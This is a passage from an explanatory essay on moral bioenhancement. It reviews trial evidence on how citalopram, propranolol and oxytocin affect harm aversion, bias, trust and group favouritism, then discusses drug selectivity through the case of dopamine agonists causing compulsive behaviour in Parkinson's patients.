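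*Impressions about harm are formed rapidly and then refined, modulated by serotonin* addresses something close to those expectations. The researchers enrolled 74 healthy adults, 42 of whom took 20 milligrams of citalopram a day for a week while the others took a placebo. Each volunteer watched four partners either split 10 pence equally or keep it all. Two partners split it equally 80 per cent of the time, and the other two did so 20 per cent of the time. The volunteers predicted each decision, then judged how much the partner was motivated by self-interest and how much by a wish to harm them. As the title indicates, serotonin affected how people refined these impressions. An SSRI might therefore change how someone treats others by changing what she thinks they intend, even if her own values stay the same.

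The longest of these courses produced no clear moral effect. In *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity* (Langley, Armand and colleagues, 2023), 32 people took 20 milligrams of escitalopram a day for an average of 26 days, while 34 others took a placebo. Escitalopram is the active one of the two mirror-image molecules that make up citalopram. The tests at the end included a moral judgement task and the ultimatum game. After correction for the number of tests, the groups did not differ significantly on any of the social and emotional tests.

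This does not refute the earlier findings. The moral task came from a different test battery, and a trial of this size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if d is about 0.7 or more, so it could easily miss an effect as large as the 2015 one on shocks to strangers. But we can't assume that the single-dose effects persist through weeks of treatment, let alone that they grow.

The course of escitalopram did make people respond less strongly to rewards and penalties in two learning tasks. Langley's team suggests that this may be related to the emotional "blunting" that many patients report. In a third task, which 64 of the volunteers did in a brain scanner, those on escitalopram learned less from punishment. Single doses of citalopram had made people give more weight to painful outcomes, so a long course may have quite a different effect. Blinding was imperfect, since 53 per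 cent of the escitalopram group guessed that they were on the drug, compared with 16 per cent of the placebo group.

### Propranolol and racial bias

Terbeck, Kahane and colleagues (2012), in *Propranolol reduces implicit negative racial bias*, gave 18 white volunteers a single 40-milligram dose of propranolol and 18 others a placebo. Two hours later the volunteers took the implicit association test, in which people sort words and faces as fast as they can using two keys. In some rounds white faces share a key with positive words and black faces share one with negative words, and in other rounds the pairing is reversed. Someone who is slower when black faces share a key with positive words gets a score above zero, which researchers interpret as an automatic bias.

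The average score was 1.02 on placebo and 0.26 on propranolol, a difference of d = 0.8. About a third of the propranolol group were faster with the reversed pairing, but nobody in the placebo group was. The drug made no difference to how warmly the volunteers said they felt towards black and white people.

The response times make the result harder to interpret. People on placebo averaged 703 milliseconds with the easier pairing and 866 with the harder one, while people on propranolol averaged 789 and 821. About two thirds of the narrowing came from slower responses to the easy pairing and a third from faster responses to the hard one, although neither change was statistically significant on its own. When the result came out, the psychologist Chris Chambers told the Science Media Centre that the drug might have altered implicit processes in general rather than racial attitudes, or that the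 slower heart rate might have caused the effect. Terbeck's team had already addressed part of this concern, pointing out that propranolol did not slow people overall and that beta blockers do not impair performance on similar tests without emotional content.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. With 18 people in each group, a difference is significant at the usual threshold only if the observed d is at least about 0.68. If the true effect is smaller than that, it will reach significance only when chance has made it look bigger.

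The same group tested the effect again in *β-Adrenoceptor blockade modulates fusiform gyrus activity to black versus white faces* (Terbeck, Kahane and colleagues, 2015). Forty white volunteers took propranolol or a placebo, looked at faces in a brain scanner and then did the bias test. The average score was again lower on propranolol, at 0.46 compared with 0.81 (d = 0.62). The difference was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts differences in the predicted direction alone. On the usual two-tailed test, the probability of such a result by chance would be about 0.08, above the standard limit of 0.05. The result weakly supports the first finding, and it is not an independent replication because the same group ran both trials.

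Propranolol reduced the response to black faces in the thalamus and in the fusiform gyrus, an area that helps people recognise faces. The researchers had expected it to reduce activity in the brain's emotional regions, but they found no such difference in the amygdala, the region most often linked to racial bias. If these results hold, propranolol may affect how people categorise a face more than how afraid they are of it.

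### Propranolol and the crying baby

*Beta adrenergic blockade reduces utilitarian judgement* (Terbeck, Kahane and colleagues, 2013) reported that propranolol, which dampens emotional arousal, made people less willing to accept harm to one person for the sake of several. The researchers had predicted the opposite, based on an influential theory that people refuse to push the man off the footbridge because the thought provokes a strong emotional reaction, and that they need effortful reasoning to overcome it.

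Forty volunteers received either 40 milligrams of propranolol or a placebo, then considered 20 dilemmas, 15 of them personal. In one, enemy soldiers are searching a house while villagers hide in the cellar, and a parent must smother a crying baby or the soldiers will find and kill everyone. The volunteers rated from 0 to 5 how acceptable the act in each dilemma was and whether they would do it themselves.

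The result was the opposite of the prediction. People on propranolol rated the harmful act as less acceptable than people on placebo did (d = 0.72), but only in the personal dilemmas. They were also more decisive, giving ratings in the middle of the scale 29 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent on placebo. Although the drug changed these judgements, it did not measurably change people's answers about whether they would perform the act, perhaps because most people in both groups were already unwilling.

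The evidence is no stronger than in the 2012 bias study. If the drug had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur with probability 0.04, just under the usual limit of 0.05, and the researchers had excluded three outlying scores from the placebo group. The volunteers also took a test of implicit attitudes that the team reported separately, so many of them were probably the same people as in the 2012 study. If so, the two findings are not independent, and a chance difference between the people given the drug and those given the placebo could have distorted both.

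Terbeck's team suggested afterwards that propranolol, like citalopram, had increased aversion to harming others, and they noted that both drugs can reduce aggression. Atomoxetine had not changed moral judgements in the 2010 trial, although it raises noradrenaline and might be expected to have the opposite effect to propranolol, which blocks some of noradrenaline's receptors. The team pointed out that atomoxetine also increases signalling at receptors that propranolol does not block. These explanations may be right, but the team had predicted the wrong direction despite having a good theory, a familiar drug and a narrow question, so on the evidence of this trial, propranolol's effect on moral judgements could not be predicted.

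### Is more aversion to harm an improvement?

Whether harm aversion is good depends on the situation. The person on citalopram who won't push the man off the footbridge respects his right not to be used as a tool, but she lets five people die. When she accepts an unfair offer in the ultimatum game, she spares the proposer a loss but lets him profit from his unfairness. Levy and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind the propranolol trials, point out that fair institutions depend on people who are willing to punish. They say we might want a strong aversion to harm in doctors and social workers but not in judges and jurors.

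Propranolol's effects are just as hard to classify. Less racial bias is surely better than more, but the drug did not change people's stated attitudes, and these trials did not measure how they treated others. Levy and colleagues also describe memory experiments in which people on propranolol were more likely to say they had not seen a word before. A witness with the same tendency would be less likely to identify anyone as the culprit, whether innocent or guilty.

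The philosophers John Harris and Sarah Chan argued that citalopram made people morally worse, in papers that Kahane and Savulescu (2013) quote and answer in *Normal Human Variation*. Harris and Chan called serotonin a "moral de-enhancer" because it turned people against utilitarian answers, increased the influence of emotion over moral reasoning, and could stop people from using force when they ought to. They gave the example of Jasper Schuringa, who overpowered a terrorist on Flight 253 while other passengers stayed in their seats, and who might not have done so if he had been more averse to harming people.

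Kahane and Savulescu replied that the example goes beyond the evidence. The 2010 dilemmas involved harm to innocent people, and most had no agreed answer, whereas almost everyone approves of stopping a terrorist. The other passengers were probably afraid rather than morally opposed to violence. And since the drug had mainly affected people high in empathy, it might not have affected Schuringa. They also questioned whether a utilitarian should dislike the result, since a strong reluctance to hurt people may lead to better consequences over a lifetime, even if it leads to worse ones in the footbridge dilemma.

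Kahane and Savulescu's main argument against Harris and Chan was that if raising serotonin makes moral judgement worse, lowering it might make it better, and methods of lowering it, such as tryptophan depletion, already exist. Everyone's serotonin level already influences their moral judgement, so a critic who opposes any change in either direction would have to show that the present level is the best one. Kahane and Savulescu thought this very unlikely, because evolution favours reproduction rather than goodness, and because people differ too much to all be at the ideal level.

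This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the citalopram result discredits moral bioenhancement as a whole. It is less convincing as a case for adjusting serotonin. A level too high for good judgement about trolley problems might be about right for everything else serotonin does. Someone who accepted Harris and Chan's complaint and lowered her serotonin to become more utilitarian should also expect, from the 2008 experiment, to reject more unfair offers. She might also become more impulsive, since Langley's team lists impulsivity among the effects of tryptophan depletion. Kahane and Savulescu accept that every intervention has some bad effects and say the overall balance is what matters. To work out that balance, researchers would have to measure many more dispositions than any of these trials did, in patients who had taken the drug for months.

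## Oxytocin: trust, group favouritism and failed replications

Oxytocin is a hormone that makes the womb contract during labour and releases milk during breastfeeding. It is also a neuromodulator that affects social bonds in some animals. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* (Leng, Leng and Ludwig, 2022) describes experiments in which injections into the brain led non-pregnant sheep to accept a lamb and helped female prairie voles to bond with a partner. These results led researchers to hope that oxytocin would make people more sociable too.

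### The trust game

In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a nasal spray of oxytocin made men more trusting. They used the trust game. *Oxytocin-Trust Link in Oxytocin-Sensitive Participants and Those Without Autistic Traits* (Kurokawa, Kinari and colleagues, 2021) describes the game in detail. An investor and a trustee each start with 12 units of money. The investor can send 0, 4, 8 or 12 units to the trustee, and the experimenter triples this amount. The trustee decides how much to give back. If the investor sends all 12 units, the trustee has 48. Splitting these equally doubles both players' money, but if the trustee keeps them all, the investor ends up with nothing.

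Kosfeld's team analysed 58 investors, half of whom took oxytocin and half a placebo. Those on oxytocin sent 17 per cent more on average, and 45 per cent of them sent the maximum every time, compared with 21 per cent on placebo. In a control experiment, chance rather than a trustee determined the investor's return. Oxytocin made no significant difference in that experiment, so the team concluded that it had increased trust and not just the willingness to gamble.

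Leng and colleagues say this became the most cited paper ever published on oxytocin, but they point out two weaknesses in its statistics. The main result was significant only on a one-tailed test. The claim that oxytocin affected trust but not risk-taking rested on one result being significant and the other not, which can happen even when two effects are nearly the same size. A direct comparison of the two experiments did not show a significant difference.

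### Six failures and a large trial

By the end of 2013, the psychologist Michael McCullough had found five later experiments on oxytocin and the trust game, and he discussed them in a blog post, *The Trouble with Oxytocin, Part I*. In a 2015 review, he and his co-authors counted six studies that had failed to replicate the 2005 result. They concluded that the evidence as a whole did not show that oxytocin causes human trust, or even that the two are reliably associated.

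None of the six was an exact copy of the original. Kurokawa and colleagues explain that the men in the 2005 experiment could talk to each other for about five minutes after taking the spray, whereas investors and trustees in the later studies had no contact. Carolyn Declerck and colleagues, including the senior author of the 2005 paper, therefore designed a study to test whether contact mattered. They preregistered it by recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. This prevents researchers from trying many analyses and presenting the most favourable one as planned.

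In *Oxytocin and Trust*, Declerck's team describes its study of 677 men in Magdeburg and Antwerp. In one condition, the men sat at a table where they could see each other and in principle talk. In the other, they had no contact. The team predicted that oxytocin would increase trust more when the men had met, and the sample was large enough to detect an effect of the size reported earlier. The results, published in 2020, showed that oxytocin had no effect on trust among men who had met. The team wrote that the simple claim that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed".

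Charlotte Kroll and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Absence of a meaningful effect of intranasal oxytocin on trusting behavior*. They tested 211 people and combined the results with data from 321 of Declerck's participants. They used equivalence testing, which checks whether the data can rule out every effect above some minimum size. Their own sample was too small to settle this, but the combined sample of 532 showed that any average effect was too small to interest most laboratories.

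In Kurokawa's own experiment in Osaka, investors on oxytocin sent an average of 8.1 units, compared with 6.9 on placebo. This is again about 17 per cent more, but the difference was not significant even on a one-tailed test. The standardised difference (d) was about 0.28, and an experiment with 48 investors in each group would detect a true effect of that size little more than a quarter of the time. The result is therefore compatible with both the 2005 finding and no effect, and the studies with larger samples are better evidence.

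### Men with little trust

Among men with a low disposition to trust, oxytocin seemed to increase trust, but only in the condition without contact. Declerck's team had not predicted this and presented it as an exploratory finding that needed confirmation. Their caution was justified, because ten independent comparisons have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result even if the drug does nothing.

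In August 2026, Vogt, Bengart and colleagues confirmed the effect in *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust*. They preregistered the hypothesis and recruited 359 men who had scored low on a trust questionnaire. In a completely anonymous trust game, men on oxytocin sent about 15 per cent more than men on placebo. When the team added 219 low-trusting men from an earlier study, the increase was 16.9 per cent. The 15 per cent figure is the safer estimate, because the earlier data may have included the results that first suggested the hypothesis.

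This is much stronger evidence than the 2005 result, because the researchers said in advance which men would respond and then tested hundreds of them. But Declerck and the economist Ernst Fehr, the senior author in 2005, worked on both the 2020 study and the new one, so it is not an independent confirmation. The University of Zurich's press release *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust* adds that nobody yet knows whether the effect also occurs in women.

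Kroll's team found no sign that oxytocin's effect depended on how trusting people already were, which seems to conflict with the new result. But a few hundred people is a small sample for testing this, because detecting a difference in effect between two halves of a sample takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. The two sets of results on average trust could also both be right. If a third of men were low in trust and sent 15 per cent more on oxytocin, while everyone else was unaffected, the average increase would be only about 5 per cent.

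It is also unclear why low-trusting men respond. If oxytocin made up for a lack of trust, the most distrustful men should change the most, but Vogt's team found no such pattern within their sample. In the Zurich release, Fehr suggests that oxytocin may strengthen the expectation that others will cooperate, or reduce the fear of being cheated. The first effect would change expectations rather than values, and the same may be true of citalopram's effect on cooperation.

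Research also suggests that the effect depends on the person. Marsh, Marsh and colleagues (2020), in *Oxytocin and the Neurobiology of Prosocial Behavior*, describe an experiment in which oxytocin increased donations to people outside the donor's own group, but only among donors low in xenophobia. In people with borderline personality disorder, who often find it hard to trust others, studies found that oxytocin reduced trust, the opposite of its effect in Vogt's low-trusting men. Dolan (2026), in *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men's generosity depending on their childhood experiences*, reports a study in which oxytocin increased donations only among men who had experienced more adversity as children.

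Such findings may be real, but researchers can also explain away almost any failed replication by saying that the effect depends on the person. Leng and colleagues give the example of a well-known result that oxytocin helps people read emotions from photographs of eyes. A later team found that people did worse on oxytocin. The team wrote that their findings showed how complex oxytocin's effects are, and did not suggest that the original result might have been a false positive. Researchers can avoid this problem by naming the group they expect to respond before the experiment, as Vogt's team did.

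### Favouring one's own group

In 2010, while the trust result was still widely accepted, Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported in *Science* that oxytocin made men favour their own group. In their game, each man belonged to a group of three that faced a rival group of three. He had 10 euros to divide between himself and two pools. Each euro in the first pool gave 50 cents to every member of his own group, including him. Each euro in the second pool did the same, but also took 50 cents from every member of the rival group. The second pool gave his group nothing extra, so his only reason to choose it over the first was to hurt the rivals or leave them worse off than his own side.

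Men on oxytocin put more into the first pool, which helped their own group, but no more into the second, which harmed the other group. In another experiment in the series, oxytocin made men less cooperative towards the rival group when that group could seriously harm their own. De Dreu's team interpreted this as the men defending their own group.

In a second paper, published in 2011, De Dreu's group gave volunteers trolley-style moral dilemmas in which they could sacrifice one person to save others. That person had either a typical Dutch name or a German or Arab one. Dutch men who had taken oxytocin were less willing to sacrifice a man with a Dutch name than one with a foreign name, while men on placebo treated the two much the same. If this is right, the drug's effect depends on who would be harmed, so it does not simply make people more averse to harm.

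Later studies have found conflicting effects. *Intranasal oxytocin interacts with testosterone reactivity to modulate parochial altruism* (Cherki, Winter and colleagues, 2024) lists several in which oxytocin promoted aggression towards an out-group, particularly in competitive settings, and others in which it made people kinder to the out-group or reduced conflict between groups. The paper uses "parochial altruism" to mean favouring one's own group while being hostile to others.

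Cherki's team ran a larger experiment and included women, whom most earlier studies had left out. They gave 204 Israeli students oxytocin or a placebo and put them in pairs. Each pair played 30 rounds against a rival pair. In every round, a player could keep two units of money or invest them for the pair. Each member of the pair with more investors received a bonus of five units, and nobody received a bonus if the pairs tied.

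Oxytocin had no significant overall effect on how often people invested. Women invested less on oxytocin than on placebo. Men invested equally often on both, and an equivalence test ruled out a large average change in either direction. But men on placebo were more likely to invest if their testosterone rose during the game, and this link disappeared in men on oxytocin.

This result fits poorly with De Dreu's experiments, which suggest that men on oxytocin should sacrifice more for their own side. But it doesn't directly contradict them, because investing in Cherki's game both helps a partner and may deny the rivals a bonus. The game therefore cannot separate loyalty from hostility, whereas De Dreu's two pools can.

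The testosterone finding also needs confirmation. The study was not preregistered, and the effect depends on the spray, the volunteer's sex and the change in testosterone together. Cherki's team measured it as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of investing and equals 1 when there is no difference. Their sample was large enough to reliably detect a three-way effect only if the ratio was above 6.71, but the ratio they found was about 5. Declerck's finding about low-trusting men also needed confirmation in 2020, but a large follow-up trial has since tested it.

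### Guilt, shame and harm

Morality also involves reactions to harm, which Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested more directly in *Oxytocin, but not vasopressin, decreases willingness to harm others*, a registered trial of 180 young Chinese adults. A third took oxytocin, a third took a placebo, and a third took vasopressin, a closely related hormone. The final analysis included 162 participants.

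The volunteers first looked at cartoons of people harming others deliberately or by accident. They imagined being the person responsible and rated their shame and guilt from 1 to 7. Compared with placebo, oxytocin increased shame (d = 0.52) and guilt (d = 0.56) over deliberate harm, but not over accidental harm. The effects were clearest in people who are not easily distressed by the suffering of others. Oxytocin did not change how bad people said they would feel overall, and all three groups expected to feel worse about accidental harm than about deliberate harm. The ratings may therefore be a poor guide to how people would feel after really hurting someone.

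The volunteers then considered 24 dilemmas. People on oxytocin were less likely than people on placebo to approve of directly harming one person to save several (d = 0.51). Oxytocin did not significantly change answers to impersonal dilemmas or to questions without moral content. These findings resemble the 2010 result for citalopram, and Zheng's team notes that SSRIs can increase the release of oxytocin. They are compatible with De Dreu's 2011 result only if oxytocin reduces the willingness to harm more for some victims than for others. Zheng's team did not vary which group the victims belonged to.

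The title of Zheng's paper contrasts oxytocin with vasopressin, and the two groups did differ significantly in shame and guilt. They did not differ significantly on the dilemmas, where the contrast relies on oxytocin, but not vasopressin, differing from placebo. This is the same kind of indirect comparison that weakened the 2005 claim about trust and risk. An earlier study had also found that oxytocin made men more willing, and women less willing, to approve of harmful acts that benefited themselves. Zheng's team found no such difference between the sexes, although they used different dilemmas. For now, the evidence that oxytocin increases aversion to harm comes from one moderately large trial of imagined situations.

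### Does the spray reach the brain?

The usual nasal dose of oxytocin is 24 international units. Leng and colleagues put this at about 40 micrograms, close to all the oxytocin stored in the human pituitary gland. But very little of it seems to enter the brain. An early estimate was that 0.002 per cent of a nasal dose reaches the cerebrospinal fluid, the liquid that surrounds the brain, and Leng and colleagues consider later work on monkeys broadly consistent with this.

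On that estimate, a standard dose would deliver about 0.8 nanograms. One nanogram injected into the brain can affect a female rat's sexual behaviour, but a human brain weighs roughly 700 times as much as a rat's. When Leng and colleagues wrote, only one study had measured oxytocin in human cerebrospinal fluid after a spray. It found no rise after 45 or 60 minutes. After 75 minutes, levels were 64 per cent higher than on placebo, but in only three people. According to Marsh and colleagues, experimenters typically begin their tests after 45 minutes.

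Marsh and colleagues are more optimistic. They describe a study in which macaques received labelled oxytocin, which researchers can distinguish from the animals' own. It reached regions along the nerves from the nose in concentrations high enough to activate oxytocin receptors when given as a nasal spray, but not when injected into a vein. Leng and colleagues appear to discuss the same experiment, but they stress that the dose was 80 units and that the labelled oxytocin was detected in both monkeys' brainstems but not in either monkey's amygdala. Many explanations of oxytocin's social effects assume that it acts in the amygdala.

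Much more of the spray enters the blood than the brain. It can raise oxytocin in the blood far above normal levels, and many organs have receptors for it. The spray could therefore affect trust indirectly, by changing appetite, stress or mood. In one comparison that Leng and colleagues cite, oxytocin reduced activity in the amygdala whether it was sprayed into the nose or injected into a vein, although the two methods had different effects elsewhere in the brain. The dose also matters, since in one experiment 24 units reduced the amygdala's response to fearful faces while 48 units increased it.

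Doubts about delivery don't disprove an effect that researchers can reproduce. If low-trusting men reliably send more money after the spray, the spray changes their behaviour by some route. But these doubts make any particular effect less likely to be real, which raises the share of positive results that are false, and small samples raise it further. Suppose researchers test 1,000 possible effects of oxytocin, of which 100 are real, and each study has a 16 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. They will find about 16 of the real effects. At the usual threshold of 5 per cent, they will also get about 45 false positives from the other 900, so about three quarters of their positive results will be wrong. If the chance of detecting a real effect were 80 per cent, about 36 per cent would be wrong.

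These inputs are only illustrative, but the field's history fits the general picture. According to a systematic review cited by Leng and colleagues, researchers had rarely tried to replicate oxytocin studies, and most attempts had failed. Larger studies were no more likely than small ones to report significant results, although they should have been if the effects were real. In a preregistered trial of 250 children and adolescents with autism, 24 weeks of daily oxytocin did not improve social functioning.

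### Is favouritism an established cost?

Critics of moral bioenhancement can use De Dreu's results to argue that a drug that makes people kinder to their own group and colder to everyone else does moral harm alongside its apparent benefit, and might make a society that used it widely more divided. But the evidence for this harm has much the same weaknesses as the evidence for the benefit. It comes mostly from single doses of a nasal spray, given to fairly small groups of men playing games for modest sums. Follow-up studies of favouritism have also had mixed results, so a critic who rejects the claim about trust because large studies failed to replicate it cannot treat favouritism as established.

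The failed trust studies do not refute favouritism either, because their participants dealt with anonymous strangers, not members of rival groups. If a drug made people give one euro more to their own group and one euro less to outsiders, and they met both equally often, their average giving would stay the same even though they treated nearly everyone differently. Researchers therefore have to measure behaviour towards each group separately.

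Even if De Dreu's 2010 result is correct, whether the favouritism it found is harmful depends on the comparison. The men gave more to their own group but did not pay more to hurt the other. Outsiders were no worse off than before, although the gap between the groups grew. Such favouritism would be a clear moral failure in a judge or an official who hands out public money, but fewer people would object to it in someone caring for a sick relative. The 2011 dilemmas are more troubling because the favouritism affected whose life people were willing to sacrifice.

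Critics can still argue, more modestly, that anyone who proposes to give a drug to large numbers of people should have to show that it is safe, and that even inconclusive evidence of harm can be reason to require a proper test. For oxytocin, such a test would include both sexes, use something like De Dreu's two pools and state its predictions in advance. If the true effect on giving were d = 0.3, the test would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, and considerably more to find out whether the effect depends on sex or on how trusting people already are.

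## Why drugs spread, and whether more selective brain interventions spread less

Several features of the brain make a drug such as citalopram likely to change more than one kind of judgement or choice, and better drug design could work around only some of these features.

### From one molecule to many functions

Neuromodulating drugs have widespread effects partly because the small clusters of cells that make each neuromodulator reach many parts of the brain. *Noradrenaline effects on social behaviour, intergroup relations, and moral decisions* (Terbeck, Savulescu and colleagues, 2016) describes one such cluster, the locus coeruleus, which supplies noradrenaline to the thalamus, hypothalamus, hippocampus and cortex. Other noradrenaline cells, lower in the brainstem, mainly control blood pressure and certain muscles. Outside the brain, noradrenaline widens the pupils and airways, speeds up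 the heart and slows digestion.

How selective a drug is in practice depends on where it acts in the chain of signals, as well as on how few proteins it binds. Crockett counts at least 17 types of serotonin receptor, which affect signalling in different ways, so extra serotonin can excite one cell and quieten its neighbour. An SSRI acts before serotonin reaches these receptors, so it indirectly stimulates every type on the receiving cells. Terbeck's team makes a similar comparison between two drugs that affect noradrenaline signalling. The antidepressant reboxetine selectively blocks noradrenaline reuptake, but the extra noradrenaline then activates both alpha and beta receptors. Propranolol blocks only two types of beta receptor, so its action is narrower.

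Crockett says serotonin has a role in vision, learning and sexual behaviour, as well as sleep and appetite. The brain can vary its serotonin signals from moment to moment and, to some extent, from region to region, but a pill raises serotonin activity in many circuits for hours, whatever the person is doing.

More of a neuromodulator is not always better, either. Some functions follow an inverted U, which means that they work best at a middle level and worse above or below it. Dopamine's effect on working memory is the usual example. A simple formula for such a curve is:

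f(x) = 100 − 4(x − b)²

Here x is the level of the neuromodulator, b is the best level, and f(x) is how well the function works. Suppose b is 5 and a drug raises everyone's level by 2. For someone who starts at 3, f(x) rises from 84 to 100, while for someone who starts at 5, it falls from 100 to 84. Their average doesn't change, so a trial that reported only averages would show no effect.

Two functions in the same person can also work best at different levels of the same neuromodulator. If a person's patience worked best at level 3 and her memory at level 5, the dose that was best for her memory would make her less patient. This would happen even if the drug did nothing except raise that neuromodulator.

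A drug's effects on any individual are hard to predict because starting levels matter. Citalopram changed moral judgements mainly in people high in empathy, and oxytocin increased trust in men who had little trust to begin with. An inverted U is only one possible reason for these differences. Even if doctors knew the curve's shape, they could not use it to choose a dose, because they have no routine test for how much serotonin is active at a patient's synapses.

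Crockett has imagined delivery systems that would target only certain receptor types in certain brain regions. Such systems could avoid many of the effects that come from wide projections and varied receptors, but would not help where the same receptors in the same region serve several functions. Nobody has yet built one for moral judgement, but researchers have tried treating Parkinson's disease by targeting specific receptors and, separately, specific regions.

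### Dopamine agonists and compulsive behaviour

Parkinson's disease kills cells that make dopamine, which makes movement slow and stiff. The standard treatment is levodopa, which the body converts into dopamine. That dopamine can act on all five types of dopamine receptor, D1 to D5. Dopamine agonists are drugs that imitate dopamine, and some favour certain receptors. According to *Dopamine Agonists and Pathologic Behaviors* (Kelley, Duker and Chiu, 2012), the agonists pramipexole and ropinirole bind strongly to the D3 receptor. US regulators approved both in the 1990s, and many doctors adopted them because the drugs controlled movement more steadily than levodopa and seemed to have milder side effects.

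Some patients then began to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively for the first time. Doctors call these behaviours impulse control disorders. Kelley and colleagues describe the first reports as unanticipated, but by 2000 doctors had recognised the link with the drugs.

Corvol and colleagues (2018), in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, followed 411 patients for up to five years, with specialists interviewing them every year. Among the 306 who had no impulse control disorder at the start, an estimated 46 per cent developed one within five years. Other studies counted how many patients had a disorder at one time, which gives lower figures. These include a North American survey of 3,090 patients, described by Kelley and colleagues, and a study of 470 patients in Luxembourg by Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), *Contributing Factors and Evolution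 of Impulse Control Disorder*.

| Study | What it measured | With agonists | Without agonists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corvol and colleagues | New disorders within five years | 51.5% | 12.4% |
| North American survey | Current disorders | 17.1% | 6.9% |
| Binck and colleagues | Current disorders | 15.4% | 6.9% |

In the North American survey, 4.4 per cent of patients on agonists had compulsive sexual behaviour. About 7 per cent had a gambling disorder, according to *Increased risk for developing gambling disorder*, a Swedish register study that reviews the earlier evidence.

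The reported rates also depend on how doctors check for compulsive behaviour. Early monitoring found rates of 2 to 8 per cent, but when doctors in one clinic asked patients directly, they found it in 24 per cent of those on effective doses. Patients may not mention the behaviour because they are ashamed or see no problem with it. Kelley and colleagues mention a man who considered his compulsive gambling beneficial because he was winning.

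Some of this behaviour would occur without the drugs. In *Evolution of impulsive–compulsive behaviors and cognition in Parkinson's disease*, 17.9 per cent of a comparison group reported impulsive or compulsive behaviour over four years, compared with 46.8 per cent of patients. *Detecting associations between behavioral addictions and dopamine agonists* (Gendreau and Potenza, 2014) cites studies suggesting that rates among agonist users might be close to those in the general population.

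None of these comparisons was a randomised trial, so patients who took agonists may have differed from the others in ways that made compulsions more likely. Scanferla and Djamshidian (2026), in *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, list developing Parkinson's at a younger age and certain personality traits among the risk factors. But Corvol's team found that the risk rose with the dose and length of treatment, and that the disorders gradually resolved after patients stopped agonists. It found no strong association with levodopa. Together, these findings are good evidence that the agonists cause many of the cases.

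### Did the preference for D3 cause the problem?

Kelley and colleagues think some dopamine agonists cause compulsive behaviour because they favour D3 receptors. These receptors are particularly common in the limbic system, where they seem to affect responses to novelty, reward and risk. Compulsive behaviour is rare in patients who take only levodopa. Doctors have also seldom reported it with bromocriptine, an older agonist that favours D2 receptors, although fewer people take that drug.

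Reports to the US drug regulator fit this explanation. *Reports of pathological gambling, hypersexuality, and compulsive shopping* (2014) analysed 2.7 million reports of serious adverse events from 2003 to 2012. For each drug, it calculated the share of reports that concerned these behaviours and divided it by the share for all other drugs. The ratio was about 456 for pramipexole and 153 for ropinirole. These ratios don't measure how much more likely each drug makes the behaviours, because doctors report a well-known side effect more often for drugs they suspect, and because the ratio also depends on how many other problems they report for each drug. The North American survey found no difference in risk between the agonists its patients took.

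A competing explanation depends on dose rather than receptor type. Parkinson's tends to damage the dopamine supply to movement circuits earlier and more severely than the supply to reward circuits. A dose that restores movement could therefore overstimulate the reward circuits, as the inverted U would predict. Scanferla and Djamshidian consider this overstimulation a likely part of the cause, combined with vulnerabilities that the disease itself creates. The Swedish study mentions a report from 2000 of ten patients who developed gambling disorders during levodopa treatment. This suggests that the problem can occur without a preference for D3, though such a preference could still make it more common.

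Kelley's team also suggests that the agonists' preference for D3 explains why they cause fewer dyskinesias (involuntary movements) than levodopa. If so, greater selectivity replaced a visible side effect with one that patients could hide, much as the relocation thesis predicts. However, the same review cites animal studies in which D3 stimulation contributes to dyskinesias, so this part of its explanation is doubtful.

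According to Kelley and colleagues, most patients with these compulsions have a single obsession and do not become generally reckless. The agonists thus somewhat resemble the imaginary Instrument B, which usually did little but occasionally caused a drastic change. The drugs may also have milder effects. In one experiment, patients without impulse control disorders repeatedly chose cards from several decks, some of which offered frequent large wins but lost money overall because of occasional heavy losses. The patients learned to avoid these decks when they were off their medication but kept choosing them when they were on it.

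The drastic changes can be very harmful. *Trait Impulsivity as a Feature of Parkinson's Disease Treatment and Progression* lists gambling debts, broken marriages and lost jobs. Kelley and colleagues cite a study in which financial and marital stress continued after the gambling had fully or partly stopped. Levy and colleagues describe a man on pramipexole who downloaded child pornography. A court acquitted him because it judged that the behaviour was out of character and the drug had induced it.

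### Where greater selectivity worked

Dopamine agonists are also a good example of selectivity reducing harm. Several early ones, including pergolide and cabergoline, were chemically related to compounds from the ergot fungus, and some patients who took them developed leaking heart valves.

In *Valvular heart disease and the use of dopamine agonists for Parkinson's disease* (2007), Antonini and colleagues used ultrasound to examine the hearts of 155 patients on agonists and 90 comparison subjects. Serious valve leaks were more common in patients on pergolide or cabergoline, but not in the 42 who took agonists unrelated to ergot. A moderate increase could easily go undetected in a group that small, but Schade, Andersohn and colleagues found the same pattern in a large database of British patients in *Dopamine Agonists and the Risk of Cardiac-Valve Regurgitation* (2007). The rate of leaking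 valves was about seven times as high with pergolide and five times as high with cabergoline. Other agonists did not raise the rate.

Pergolide and cabergoline probably damage heart valves because they activate a serotonin receptor called 5-HT2B in addition to dopamine receptors. According to *Motor and nonmotor complications in Parkinson's disease*, lisuride is also related to ergot but does not activate 5-HT2B, and it is not known to damage heart valves. This fits the first premise of the reduction thesis, because the harm came from a protein that the treatment did not need to affect. Chemists can remove this kind of side effect without weakening the treatment.

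Compulsive behaviour is a harder side effect to remove because it probably arises from dopamine signalling itself. Pramipexole and ropinirole are unrelated to ergot and don't seem to damage heart valves, yet they have the two highest reporting ratios for gambling and similar compulsions. Switching a patient from pergolide to pramipexole could therefore protect her heart, but she might still start to gamble.

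In September 2026, the US regulator approved tavapadon, an agonist that acts on dopamine D1 and D5 receptors instead of D2 and D3 (Ciccone, 2026, *FDA Approves Tavapadon for the Treatment of Parkinson Disease*). The hope is that it improves movement with fewer mental side effects. *Fixed-Dose Tavapadon for Early Parkinson Disease* (2026) reports that patients' scores for movement and daily activities improved by about 12 points relative to placebo (d above 1.1).

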